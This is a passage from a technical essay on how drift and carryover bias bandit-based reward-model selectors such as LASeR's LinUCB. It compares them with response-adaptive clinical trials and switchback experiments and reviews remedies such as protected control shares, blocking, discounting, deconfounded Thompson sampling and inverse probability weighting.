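This lock-in follows from the formulas, but nobody has observed it in LASeR. The nearest direct evidence is that LinUCB collapsed to a single reward model in Wu and Lu's experiments. They don't attribute the collapse to a trend, however, and it doesn't by itself show that LinUCB settled on the wrong model.

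### Evidence against a large effect in LASeR

LASeR's raw scores probably climb within each iteration and fall back at the start of the next. LASeR renews the reference model in the DPO loss at every iteration, and if training resumes from that same model, the loss returns to its starting value of about 0.69. Reward models used late in an iteration would still gain an advantage, but it could not build up from one iteration to the next.

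This protection is complete only for chat. The loss for reasoning tasks has a second term that does not involve the reference model, so renewing the reference does not reset that term.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the scores on GSM8K settled after six to eight iterations, with the more effective reward models still ahead. If nearly every score had hit the ceiling, those differences should have disappeared. But the run lasted only ten iterations, so the scores were changing for most of it.

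Accuracy gives an indirect test. Exp3 keeps exploring and its totals don't favour models used late, yet on the reasoning sets it did only 0.07 points better than LinUCB. Settling on the wrong model could have lowered accuracy by much more, since a policy trained with OLMo alone averaged 71.62, against 75.13 with Qwen alone. Accuracy also stayed almost level when Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the pool from four reward models to as many as eight by adding weaker ones. LinUCB therefore doesn't seem to have settled on a bad model in these runs. It could still have favoured Zephyr over Qwen with little effect on accuracy, because a policy trained with Zephyr alone did just 0.26 points worse than one trained with Qwen alone.

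An error of that kind would matter more to someone who treats the selector's choices as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage rates could help analyze domains that have no benchmark. Without one, a reader would have no accuracy figure to show that a model's high usage came from good timing.

A direct test would put two copies of the same reward model in the pool under different names and measure how often the selector ends up strongly preferring one of them. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Wu and Lu report such a test, and there seems to be none elsewhere in the literature on reward-model selection. The bias is a plausible hazard of LASeR's design, but its size has not been measured.

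### A bandit that led early and then failed to switch

There is a clearer failure in a neighbouring field. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, used selectors to divide training time among several learning agents. In one experiment, five agents used the same algorithm with different step sizes, from 0.01 down to 0.000001, to learn to control simulated bodies. In each round the selector picked one agent, which acted for an episode and then updated its policy. Afshar and Pacchiano compared six selectors on three tasks, with three random seeds each.

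A standard UCB rule earned the highest rewards at first, but then its performance levelled off. The selection records show that this was because it kept using a step size that worked best early in training and did not switch to those that worked better later. This happened even though UCB's exploration bonus grows with time. LinUCB's bonus lacks that growth, so it offers less protection against the same mistake.

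Two *regret-balancing* selectors performed best. One, D³RB, computes $\hat d_i \sqrt{n_i}$ for each agent, where $n_i$ is the agent's number of turns and $\hat d_i$ estimates how far it falls short of the best achievable reward, and gives the next turn to the agent with the smallest value. When an agent's average reward drops too far below the best agent's, D³RB doubles its $\hat d_i$. An agent whose estimate is twice another's gets about a quarter as many turns, but it still gets some. Exp3 also explores throughout, but it did worse than both regret-balancing selectors, so continued exploration was not enough by itself.

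The best agent changed during training, so the experiment involves relative drift. Each agent also had its own policy, which improved only when that agent had a turn, whereas LASeR's reward models don't learn and all train the same policy. The study is therefore good evidence that a standard bandit can fail when its arms change during training, but we can learn little from it about how large the problem is for reward models.

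*ORSO*, which also trains a separate policy for each reward function, warns that greedy selection can get stuck on a reward function whose policy improves quickly and then levels off. Its sharpest guarantee doesn't cover every such case, because the proof assumes that the best candidate's cumulative expected reward is at least as high as every other candidate's at all stages. That assumption rules out a candidate that starts slowly and later overtakes the early leader.

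### Where the comparison with trials fails

The argument so far has covered only drift that comes from outside the selector, like the drift caused by improvements in nursing care during a trial. In training, the selector also causes drift through the evaluators it chooses, which seldom has an equivalent in trials.

This induced drift can raise or lower an evaluator's score. The length evaluator's score may rise with use because the policy learns to favour longer answers. But once all the answers are equally padded, the evaluator can separate them only by trivial differences, so its labels may become harder to learn from and its score may fall. Because even the direction of the effect is uncertain, no general correction is available.

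Early choices also affect how accurate the reward models are later, because they help determine how far the policy's answers move from each model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the resulting error carries into the policy's updates, so even unlimited labels on early answers and unlimited training may not produce the best policy.

The solver–auditor experiment shows how much using an arm occasionally can differ from using it throughout. Agarwal and colleagues call their setting path-dependent. At the end of the adaptive run, the selector's estimates placed the default reward profile among the best of the eight. Yet in a separate run that used only the default profile, the value of the models' behaviour stayed negative. The adaptive run reached clearly positive values, and wrong answers fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's outputs. At the end of the default-profile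 run, they made up 59.8%.

Agarwal and colleagues mention the high estimate only to show that the default was a fair baseline. The estimate also suggests that the profile did well when other profiles had prepared the models for it, but badly on its own. Each method had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the contrast. Even so, discounting can't resolve the contrast, because it gives more weight to recent results, which still depend on what came before.

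### Carryover and switchback experiments

Crossover trials resemble reward model selection more closely than RAR does. They give each patient both treatments in turn, in random order. If the first drug is still acting when the second begins, some of its effects may be attributed to the second. Statisticians call this *carryover*, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion to William Cochran in 1939. Trialists usually leave a *washout* period between treatments so that the first drug's effects can fade. Waiting doesn't help with a language model, because its weights keep every update until later updates change them. But a team can reload a copy of the policy saved before the earlier evaluator was used, which removes that evaluator's effects more completely than a washout period can remove a drug's.

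Technology companies face carryover in *switchback experiments*, which switch a whole system back and forth between two options. If a ride-hailing company tests a new pricing rule on half the drivers in a city, it will also affect the other half, who compete for the same passengers. The company therefore applies one rule to the entire city for an hour or two, then randomly picks the rule for the next period. Like the policy, the city is a single unit that receives every treatment in sequence.

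Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, write the outcome in period $t$ as $Y_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)$, where each $w$ is 1 for the new option and 0 for the old. The outcome thus depends on the whole sequence of assignments so far. Four periods allow 16 sequences, of which the experiment reveals one. To make progress, they assume that effects last at most $m$ periods. If $m$ is 1, the third outcome is the same after the sequence 1, 1, 1 as after 0, 1, 1. The quantity of interest is the average difference between using one option steadily and using the other steadily:

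$$\tau = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\big[Y_t(1,\dots,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0)\big]$$

Each bracketed list covers the current period and the $m$ periods before it. The assumption is reasonable for ride-hailing because the effect of a price surge typically fades within an hour or two.

Carryover slows estimation even when it fades. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies systems in which the influence of the past decays at a geometric rate. With standard designs, the estimation error shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$ in the length $T$ of the experiment, instead of the usual $T^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes eight times as long instead of four times. Discarding the first observations after each switch recovers almost all of the lost speed, provided the carryover does fade.

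There is little reason to expect a policy in training to forget this quickly. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model would pull the policy back towards its starting point, which might limit how long an early evaluator's influence lasts. LASeR instead moves the reference along with the policy, which stops a trend in the DPO loss from building up across iterations but also removes this possible limit on carryover.

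*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists conditions under which switchbacks may be unsuitable, including large carryover, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems. Reward-model selection can easily meet all three. Longer blocks help with carryover, but they leave fewer independent assignments in a run of a given length. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) stresses that an experiment can produce many observations from few such assignments. Agarwal and colleagues keep each reward profile fixed for 150 optimization steps before they score it, because a score taken too soon would not reflect the profile in use. Their run of 12,000 steps therefore had only 80 choices, an average of ten per profile. Even blocks this long don't remove carryover that persists, because each block starts from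 the models that the last one produced.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that standard regret loses much of its meaning when losses depend on earlier choices. Standard regret compares the player's losses with those a different arm would have incurred, but it assumes that the world would still have reacted to the player's original choices.

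They define *policy regret* instead, where "policy" means a way of choosing arms, not a language model. Let $X_1,\dots,X_t$ be the arms chosen so far and $f_t$ the loss in round $t$. Compared with the best constant choice $y$, policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

The second sum is the total loss the player would have had by choosing $y$ in every round. Standard regret replaces $f_t(y,\dots,y)$ with the expected value of $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$, which changes only the latest choice.

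Their simplest example is easy to adapt to reward models. Suppose that using the length evaluator on the first batch permanently ruins the policy, so that every later batch has a loss of 1 whichever evaluator scores it. Any other first choice leaves all losses at zero. A selector that starts with the length evaluator half the time will lose about 500 on average over 1,000 batches. Its standard regret is zero, because in every round all the evaluators would have had the same loss, but its policy regret is about 500. A selector can thus achieve low standard regret by what Arora and colleagues call "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", since the damage it does raises the losses of the alternatives too.

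They prove that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds in every such environment. A guarantee is possible if losses depend only on the current choice and the last $m$. The method is to keep each arm for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and give the bandit one average loss per block. If $R(J)$ bounds the original algorithm's standard regret over $J$ rounds, policy regret is at most

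$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer blocks shrink the middle term, which accounts for carryover, but leave the bandit fewer choices to learn from. For Exp3 with the best block length, the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. The bound is weak for runs of realistic length. With four arms, 10,000 rounds and a memory of ten rounds, it is about 6,400, or 0.64 per round, when the loss in each round is at most 1.

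These are worst-case results against an adversary. A language model in training isn't an adversary, so actual policy regret may be far smaller. But the objection to the usual measure still applies whenever losses depend on earlier choices.

### What one run can identify

A single training run follows one sequence of evaluators, but four evaluators allow more than a million possible sequences in the first ten batches. The record of one run can show which evaluator judged each batch, what score followed, and whether an evaluator's scores changed over repeated use. If the selector chose at random with known probabilities, the record can also support estimates of an evaluator's immediate effect on the score, given the policy at that point. A LinUCB run's record cannot support these estimates because LinUCB chooses deterministically.

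Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from a single run how the policy would have turned out under a different sequence of evaluators, or how much each evaluator contributed to the final policy. A high average score for one evaluator might reflect good labels, good timing, or a policy that earlier evaluators had left in a favorable state. Repeating the run with new seeds helps with chance variation, but if the selector makes similar choices each time, we still don't observe the results of other sequences.

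Training a separate policy with each evaluator alone provides the comparison that policy regret requires. Nguyen and colleagues did this for all four of their reward models. If the payoff is final accuracy on the reasoning sets, LASeR's policy regret was negative, because LASeR finished 1.19 points above the best constant choice. In Wu and Lu's experiments, which used a different pool, LASeR finished below the best constant choice on every benchmark. Neither result depends on the selector's own scores, so a trend in those scores cannot distort the comparison. However, the comparison requires one full training run for every evaluator in the pool, which is much of the computation that adaptive selection is supposed to save.

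## Assignment rules that hold up under drift

Restricting how the selector assigns evaluators can make its comparisons less sensitive to changes over time, and it takes fewer resources than training a separate policy with each evaluator. Trialists have tested several such restrictions, and bandit researchers have developed rules for payoffs that change.

### A protected share for the control arm

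Many trials compare several new treatments with a control, usually the existing treatment. The *controlled* version of the Gittins-based rule adapts the shares of the new treatments but keeps the control's allocation probability at or above $1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of new treatments. With two new treatments, each patient has at least a one-in-three chance of being assigned to the control.

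Suppose such a trial has three equally good arms and 300 patients in each of two stages. In the first stage, each arm gets 100 patients. In the second, the control gets 100, treatment A gets 180 and treatment B gets 20. If the success rate rises from 30% to 50% between stages, A finishes at 42.9%, the control at 40% and B at 33.3%. A's false lead over the control is 2.9 points, because the control's patients enter evenly throughout the trial. Its false lead over B is 9.5 points, as large as in the two-armed example. Protecting the control's share of patients makes comparisons with the control more reliable, but does little for comparisons between the other arms.

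In Villar and colleagues' simulations of three-armed trials, the controlled rule kept the type I error rate near 5% even when success rates rose by 24 points. They also simulated trials of 100 patients in which one new treatment had a 57.5% success rate and the other two arms had 30%. With no trend, the controlled rule produced 15.8% more successes than equal assignment (about 45 instead of 39). With the largest trend, the gain was 13.4%, and the rule's power hardly changed.

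The controlled rule gives fewer patients the best treatment than the unprotected rule does. In trials of 200 patients with a changing mix of patients, equal assignment averaged 117 successes, the controlled rule 126 and the unprotected rule 135. The controlled rule's gain over equal assignment was only 8%. But when the analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics, the controlled rule detected the better treatment in 77% of trials, compared with 70% for equal assignment and 37% for the unprotected rule.

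A selector could likewise give one reference evaluator a fixed share of the batches throughout training, such as a quarter in a pool of four, and use its scores to track the common drift. A sensible reference is the evaluator that the team would otherwise have used alone, since those batches would have gone to it anyway. However, the selector could still miss an improvement in an evaluator it rarely uses.

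### Limits on extreme probabilities

Trialists also limit how far any arm's probability can move. *Clipping* sets a minimum and a maximum, while *tuning* pulls the probabilities towards equality, often more strongly at the start. In the two-stage example, a 90:10 split in the second stage gave treatment A a false lead of 9.5 points. The false lead would have been 4.2 points with a 70:30 split and 2.0 points with a 60:40 split.

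*Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025) compared tuned and untuned Thompson sampling in simulated 86-patient trials based on ARREST, a trial of a resuscitation method for cardiac arrest. When the treatments were identical, a standard significance test gave false positives in 20.9% of trials with the untuned rule, 10.0% with the tuned rule and 5.9% with equal assignment. When survival was 37% on the new treatment and 12% on the old one, the tuned rule gave the better treatment to 69% of patients and the untuned rule to 84%. These simulations are evidence that tuning limits the damage from early luck, but they had no time trend, so the case for tuning under drift rests on the arithmetic above.

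With four evaluators, a minimum probability of 5% each would still let the selector give 85% of the batches to the top-ranked one. Over the 420 batches in one pass through GSM8K, the lowest-ranked evaluator would still judge about 21. This would prevent the permanent exclusion that LinUCB allows, though LinUCB would need an added random step to apply the minimum. If the other three evaluators averaged 0.1 below the top-ranked one, using them for 15% of the batches would lower the overall average by 0.015.

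A minimum keeps new evidence coming in about every evaluator, whatever the pattern of drift. But it doesn't balance that evidence over time. In the two-stage example, the false lead arose even though treatment B kept 10% of the second-stage patients.

### An initial period of equal assignment

Most response-adaptive trials start with a *burn-in*, a period of equal assignment before the odds begin to change. Pin and colleagues note that 88% of the trials in Wilson and colleagues' review had one, usually without a stated reason for its length. They propose a formula for the number of patients per arm:

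$$b = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1000\,n}{n+1000}\,(r+\epsilon)^{\delta}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of patients, $r$ measures how quickly the rule moves away from equal assignment, and $\epsilon$ measures how far its final split tends to fall outside the range between equal assignment and its target. The exponent $\delta$ is the expected difference between the success rates, divided by a measure of their variability. Since $r+\epsilon$ is below 1, a smaller expected difference requires a longer burn-in. For untuned Thompson sampling in the ARREST setting, $r+\epsilon$ is 0.22 and $\delta$ is 0.43, so the burn-in is 20 patients per arm, or nearly half the trial.

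Compared with a burn-in of two patients per arm, this reduced false positives on the standard test from 20.9% to 13.8%, still far above 5%. On a second test that is more reliable in adaptive trials, power rose from 41% to 66%, though equal assignment reached 80%. The share of patients on the better treatment fell from 84% to 74%. Pin and colleagues report that *A burn-in(g) question*, from the same year, also found that a longer burn-in reduces the excess false positives but doesn't eliminate them.

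Neither result shows that a burn-in protects against a time trend. The first stage of the two-stage example was itself a burn-in that covered half the trial. A burn-in makes the assignment odds less likely to shift because of luck, but once they do shift, the less-favored arm's patients still come mostly from the early period.

In reward-model selection, a burn-in would guard against a bad start. Suppose the selector's scores vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two evaluators' averages then has a standard error of 0.24 after three batches each, and 0.06 after fifty. But fifty batches for each of four evaluators would take up nearly half a pass through GSM8K, and the averages would reflect the evaluators' performance on an early policy. The burn-in offers no protection if their ranking changes later, whether or not the selector's own choices caused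 the change.

### Constant ratios within blocks

A blocked design recalculates the assignment odds only between blocks of patients. Because the odds are constant within each block, a trend common to all treatments cancels out on average when the treatments are compared within that block. The final analysis must make those comparisons before combining the results. Blocking alone doesn't solve the problem, since the two-stage example had constant odds within each stage and the problem still occurred.

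Chandereng and Chappell tested different numbers of blocks in 200-patient trials using their Bayesian rule. In the table, the trend is a 25-point rise in success rates. The last two columns cover trials with this trend in which one treatment was 20 points better.

| Number of blocks | Type I error, no trend | Type I error, with trend | Power | Patients on the better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
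| 1 (equal odds throughout) | 5% | 5% | 89% | 100 |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 86% | 134 |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 83% | 154 |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 82% | 161 |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 32% | 162 |
| Odds updated after every patient, no blocks | 7% | 14% | 90% | 162 |

With two or five blocks, the trend did not raise the error rate. The remaining excess was the same without a trend, so it must have another cause. With 20 blocks, the error rate was high with or without the trend. Blocks of two patients had the lowest power because both patients often received the same treatment, which left nothing to compare. The rule without blocks had 90% power, but the trend inflated that figure. Using two blocks reduced the overestimate of the better treatment's advantage from 7 points to 1.

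A selector could hold its probabilities constant for blocks of 50 batches and compare evaluators only within each block. This would handle common drift of any shape, as long as each block included the evaluators being compared. An evaluator with a 5% chance of selection would be missing from about 8% of 50-batch blocks and 36% of 20-batch blocks. Longer blocks make such gaps less likely, but they delay the response to relative drift and don't remove carryover.

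### Why forgetting old scores is not enough

Bandit researchers have mostly dealt with changing payoffs by giving old results less influence. Exp3 instead corrects for how often the player chose each arm.

| Method | Treatment of old scores | Drift it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Weight shrinks steadily with age | Gradual change or occasional jumps |
| Sliding window | Full weight, then none after a fixed number of rounds | Gradual change or occasional jumps |
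| Change detection | Full weight until a test signals a change, then a fresh start | Mainly jumps between stable periods |
| Exp3 | Full weight, after division by the selection probability | Any pattern that doesn't depend on the player's choices |

Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, give guarantees for discounting under both gradual change and jumps. They measure regret against the best choice in *each* round, a stricter standard than the best single arm. For gradual change, write $P_T$ for the total distance that the unknown parameters move over $T$ rounds. As $P_T$ and $T$ vary, their bound on average regret per round is proportional to

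$$\left(\frac{P_T}{T}\right)^{1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If the parameters keep moving at a steady pace, this ratio stays constant, and a longer run doesn't improve the bound. Drift would have to slow to a sixteenth of its pace to halve it. Lee and Oh also adopt the field's standard assumption that the drift comes from outside, so their guarantee doesn't cover induced drift.

Discounting helps a selector track relative drift. Suppose a selector uses evaluator X for the first 20 batches and evaluator Y for the next 80, and multiplies the weight of every old score by 0.95 after each batch. If it uses X again at batch 101, X's 20 old scores together weigh a fifth as much as the new one, so the new score makes up 83% of X's average, compared with less than 5% without discounting. If X has improved, its average will reflect the change immediately.

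But discounting doesn't make the comparison between X and Y fair. Suppose instead that the two are equally good and common drift raises every score by 0.005 per batch. At batch 100, Y leads by 0.25 if all scores have equal weight and by 0.35 with discounting. Discounting enlarges this false lead because it moves Y's average towards its latest and highest scores, while X has no scores after batch 20. A sliding window of 50 batches would drop all of X's scores, leaving nothing to compare. A fair comparison needs scores from both evaluators at similar times, which requires a minimum probability or a blocked design.

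Forgetting also discards useful data. At a discount of 0.95, the total weight of all scores never exceeds that of 20 new ones, and that total covers all the evaluators. Change detection avoids this loss in stable periods, but it can't detect a change in an evaluator that the selector has stopped using. Testing each evaluator's scores separately may also flag drift shared by all evaluators as a change in just one. Exp3's correction avoids the false lead on average.

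### A router for changing conditions

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, applies discounting to LinUCB in a router, a program that decides which of several language models should answer each request. When the router updates model $j$ after $d$ requests, it first shrinks that model's old record:

$$A_j \leftarrow \gamma^{d} A_j + c\,c^\top, \qquad b_j \leftarrow \gamma^{d} b_j + r\,c$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.997, a result loses half its weight after about 230 requests. The router also raises the exploration bonus of models it hasn't used recently, by a factor of up to about 14. LASeR's version of LinUCB lacks this feature.

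In one test with three phases of 608 prompts each, the router chose between three models under a budget that limited its average spending. In the second phase, Taberner-Miller lowered the quality scores of one model, Mistral-Large, by about 18% without changing its price. At a moderate budget, the router responded to the scores alone, and the model's share of requests fell from 71% to 50%. The router was slow to return to the model after its quality went back to normal. The model's share recovered only to 54%, although the average quality of the answers reached 97.5% of its original level.

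Only one model changed in the test, so the drift was relative. Taberner-Miller had also scored every model's answers in advance, so the router's choices couldn't affect later quality, whereas a selector's choices can. Forgetting also has a drawback in stable conditions. According to Taberner-Miller, developers who tune a router only for those conditions typically end up with no forgetting.

### Deconfounded Thompson sampling

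Instead of forgetting old results, a selector can model the conditions in which they arose. Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, call their version of this idea *deconfounded Thompson sampling*. In the simplest case, the result of using arm $i$ in round $t$ is

$$R_{t,i} = m_i + \epsilon_t + W_{t,i}$$

where $m_i$ is the arm's lasting quality, $\epsilon_t$ is a shift that affects all arms equally in that round, and $W_{t,i}$ is random noise. The shared shift changes smoothly, so that its values in rounds $t$ and $s$ have a correlation of $\exp(-|t-s|/\kappa)$. If $\kappa$ is 100, the correlation is 0.90 for rounds 10 apart and 0.05 for rounds 300 apart.

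The algorithm keeps a joint probability distribution over the arms' qualities and the shared shifts $\epsilon_t$. In each round it draws one sample from this distribution, chooses the arm with the highest sampled quality, and uses the result to update the whole distribution. If an arm does well when every arm was doing well, the update attributes much of that success to $\epsilon_t$.

In the two-stage trial, ordinary Thompson sampling estimated a probability of about 0.9 that A was the better treatment. A deconfounded version that allowed for a large shift between the stages would estimate a probability close to 0.5, because the treatments performed equally well within each stage. If a stage had used only A, it would have provided almost no information about the difference between A and B, however many patients it included.

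The full model also allows relative drift. An arm may do better on some days of the week than others, for instance, and the aim is then to find the arm with the best average over a stated mix of days. Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which the arm chosen in round $t$ falls short of the best arm on that average. With $k$ arms and results that arrive immediately, Qin and Russo prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\iota\,k\log k}{\text{Precision}_{t-1}}}$$

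The precision measures what the player *could* know by now. If the player had used a single arm in every round so far, some variance would remain in the estimate of that arm's average. The precision is the inverse of that variance for the arm where the variance is largest. If conditions so far have been typical and the noise has a variance of 1, the precision is roughly the number of rounds. If the rounds so far haven't included a Sunday, the precision may stay low, because no amount of data from Monday can settle how an arm will do on Sunday.

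The factor $\iota$ is at least 9, so for four arms the bound is at best about 10 divided by the square root of the precision. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 10,000 rounds in the typical case. Therefore, the guarantee is loose for a training run of a few thousand batches, though actual performance may be much better.

The proof uses the fact that Thompson sampling selects each arm with a probability equal to its probability of being best. Let $p$ be the selection probability of the best arm. The average of $1/p$ then equals the number of arms, because each arm contributes its probability of being best divided by its probability of selection, and this ratio is 1. With four evaluators, if the model is right, the chance that the best one has a selection probability below 1/80 is at most 5% at any given moment, so Thompson sampling will rarely collect too little data on it.

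A UCB rule has no such protection, even with the same model of changing conditions. Qin and Russo describe a two-day experiment in which each arm may perform differently on each day. During the first day, no observation can reduce the uncertainty about the second, so one arm's bonus stays high and the rule keeps choosing that arm. It never observes how the other arm performs on the first day, so it may pick the wrong arm at the end, even if the experiment has many rounds. In a simulated week-long experiment with 100 users per day, deconfounded Thompson sampling ended with a nearly optimal arm, while ordinary Thompson sampling and the UCB version did not. Splitting the users evenly led to an equally good final choice but lost more reward during the experiment.

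BayesianRouter already uses Thompson sampling with normal distributions, so adding a shared shift would be a modest change. Adding one to LASeR would be harder because a single evaluator judges each batch, so every score mixes that evaluator's quality with the shift. The model could separate the two only by assuming that neighbouring batches have similar conditions. Someone would also have to choose $\kappa$, though Qin and Russo expect most choices to be more robust than assuming no drift.

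The guarantee would not hold in either case, because it requires that the player's choices not affect later conditions, and a selector changes the policy with every batch. The method is also designed to find the best evaluator on average over a stated mix of conditions, whereas a selector may need the best one for the current policy.

### Scoring the same outputs with every evaluator

Doctors can't test two competing treatments separately on one patient at the same time, so a trial has to compare different patients, or the same patient at different times. With text, every evaluator can score the same answers from the current policy, and the team can check all the rankings against the same trusted labels.

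Running every model on every request multiplies the cost by the number of models, as Taberner-Miller points out for routers. A sample is much cheaper. In LASeR, the policy writes 480 responses per batch, and one reward model scores them all. A 5% sample would be 24 responses, for example two answers to each of 12 prompts. If the other three evaluators also scored the sample, they would add 72 scores, or 15% of the original number:

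$$0.05 \times (4-1) = 0.15$$

Scoring all the responses with all four evaluators would add 300% to the scoring compute. The 15% figure assumes that each evaluator takes the same compute to run, and it leaves out the time to load the models. The team can reduce that time by saving the sampled responses and scoring them together every 50 batches, since an evaluator whose weights don't change gives the same scores later.

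The trusted labels may well cost more than the scores, especially if people provide them. But each label can be used for all four evaluators, and comparing the evaluators on the same pairs is more precise. Fifty batches would yield 600 pairs. Suppose two evaluators are about equally accurate and disagree on 20% of these pairs. Exactly one evaluator matches the trusted label on each pair where they disagree, and the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.8 points. If each evaluator judged a separate set of 600 pairs with about 75% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the four evaluators would need 2,400 labels in total. Wu and Lu's replay test also favoured comparing reward models on the same pairs.

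With such a sample, common drift no longer favours whichever evaluator the selector has used most recently. Relative drift appears as a change in the ranking from one sample to the next. Discounting also becomes safe, because every evaluator's record covers the same dates. The selector doesn't need to explore to learn about accuracy, because the sample includes results for evaluators it isn't using.

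The sample still can't show how training on each evaluator would change the policy. The length evaluator might agree well with the trusted labels today, yet training on it might fill the policy's answers with padding within 50 batches. The comparison may also be unfair to the evaluator used for most of the training, because the policy has had time to learn its mistakes. An unused evaluator could look better only because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit it, and its lead might disappear soon after the selector switches to it.

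To measure the effect of training with each evaluator, the team would have to copy the current policy, train each copy with a different evaluator, and compare the copies by a trusted judgement, as *RHyVE* did for robot control. With four evaluators and 20 batches per copy, one comparison takes 80 batches of training and shows only the effect of each evaluator's first 20 batches.

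## Analyses that stay valid under drift

Once a trial or training run is over, any further correction for drift has to come from the analysis. An analyst can compare the arms within short periods, weight each outcome using its assignment probability, model the trend, or rerun the assignment rule on the recorded outcomes. All four methods can handle drift common to all arms, but they usually lose some precision or power.

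### Stratification by time

A stratified analysis splits the trial into time blocks, compares the arms within each block, and takes a weighted average of the differences. In the two-stage example, the difference is zero in both stages, so the average is zero whatever the weights, and A's false lead of 9.5 points disappears. Outcomes can change in any way between blocks, but within each block either the odds or the outcomes must stay roughly constant. Otherwise, the block will contain a smaller version of the same error.

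Karrison and colleagues found excess false positives when success rates rose by 12 points. Villar and colleagues recount that stratifying by stage removed the excess. But Robertson and colleagues warn that stratifying can make a trial less efficient, so that it needs more patients and may give more of them the inferior treatment.

Much of the loss comes from blocks with unequal group sizes. The variance of a difference between two groups is roughly proportional to $1/n_A + 1/n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes. For 100 patients, this sum is 0.111 with a 90:10 split and 0.04 with an equal split. The second stage of the example therefore gives an estimate of the difference only as precise as 36 evenly divided patients would. If the analyst weights each stage by its precision, the combined estimate has a standard error of 8.0 points. A trial with equal assignment throughout would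 reach that precision with about 142 patients instead of 200.

Small blocks cause a different problem. *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error* (Simon and Simon, 2011) points out that earlier proofs of error control for blocked adaptive designs assume very large blocks. That may help explain why Chandereng and Chappell's Bayesian rule gave about 15% false positives with 20 blocks of ten patients, even without a trend.

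An analyst could apply the same method to a finished training run, but most selectors update after every batch, so the odds of choosing each evaluator change within any block drawn afterwards. Suppose raw scores rise by 0.01 per batch over a block of 50 batches. Evaluator X scores 5 of the first 25 batches and 20 of the last 25, and an equally good evaluator Y scores the rest. X's average score will be about 0.15 higher than Y's. Shorter blocks reduce this error, but more of them will lack one of the evaluators and contribute nothing to the comparison.

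### Weighting by the assignment probability

*Inverse probability weighting* divides each outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it. With $n$ patients in the trial, the estimated success rate of treatment $k$ is

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i = k}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_{k,i}}$$

where $a_i$ is the treatment that patient $i$ received, $Y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\pi_{k,i}$ is the probability that patient $i$ would receive treatment $k$. In the two-stage example, A's 15 early successes count as 15/0.5 = 30 and its 45 later ones as 45/0.9 = 50. B's count as 15/0.5 = 30 and 5/0.1 = 50. Both treatments come to (30 + 50)/200 = 40%, the true average over the two stages.

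Exp3 uses the same division during training. On average, the division gives every patient the same weight in both arms, whether they enrolled early or late, so the shape of the trend doesn't matter. The weights also remove the bias that adaptation causes even when there is no trend. Robertson and colleagues note that Bowden and Trippa proposed the weights for that purpose.

The analyst must know the probabilities, and none of them can be zero. Probabilities close to zero are also a problem, because a few outcomes then dominate the estimate. If the true success rate is 50%, each patient's contribution has a variance of $0.5/\pi - 0.25$, where $\pi$ is the patient's probability of receiving the treatment. The table shows the result for an estimate based on 100 patients with the same $\pi$.

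| Probability of receiving the treatment | One success counts as | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 points |
| 10% | 10 | 22 points |
| 1% | 100 | 71 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 224 points |

When the probability of assignment to the treatment is 1%, the estimate will be zero in about 61% of trials because nobody recovers on the treatment. One recovery makes the estimate 100%, and two make it 200%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients would lower the standard error in the second row to about 16 points but add a small bias. Setting a minimum probability during the trial helps more, because with a floor of 5%, no outcome can count more than 20 times.

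Applied to a training run, the method estimates the average score an evaluator would have received if it had judged each batch, given the policy as it was at that moment. This estimate stays valid under induced drift, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened if that evaluator had been used throughout the run. The method can't be used with LinUCB, which doesn't randomize. For BayesianRouter, an analyst with the right records could approximate each selection probability by repeating the selector's random draws many times. Its Thompson sampling sets no minimum for these probabilities, so some might be tiny.

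### Regression on time

A third method estimates the trend and the treatment effect together. For success-or-failure outcomes, the usual model is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_t\,t + \beta_1 a$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the block in which the patient enrolled, and $a$ is 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the control. The coefficient $\beta_t$ measures the trend, and $\beta_1$ measures the difference between treatments at any given time.

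Villar and colleagues tested this on simulated trials of two identical treatments with 100 patients in five blocks. Success rates rose by 24 percentage points, and the model had the correct form for the trend.

| | Equal assignment | Gittins-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| False positives for the treatment | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Average estimate of $\beta_t$ (true value 0.272) | 0.251 | 0.183 |
| Trials in which the trend was significant | 40% | 19% |

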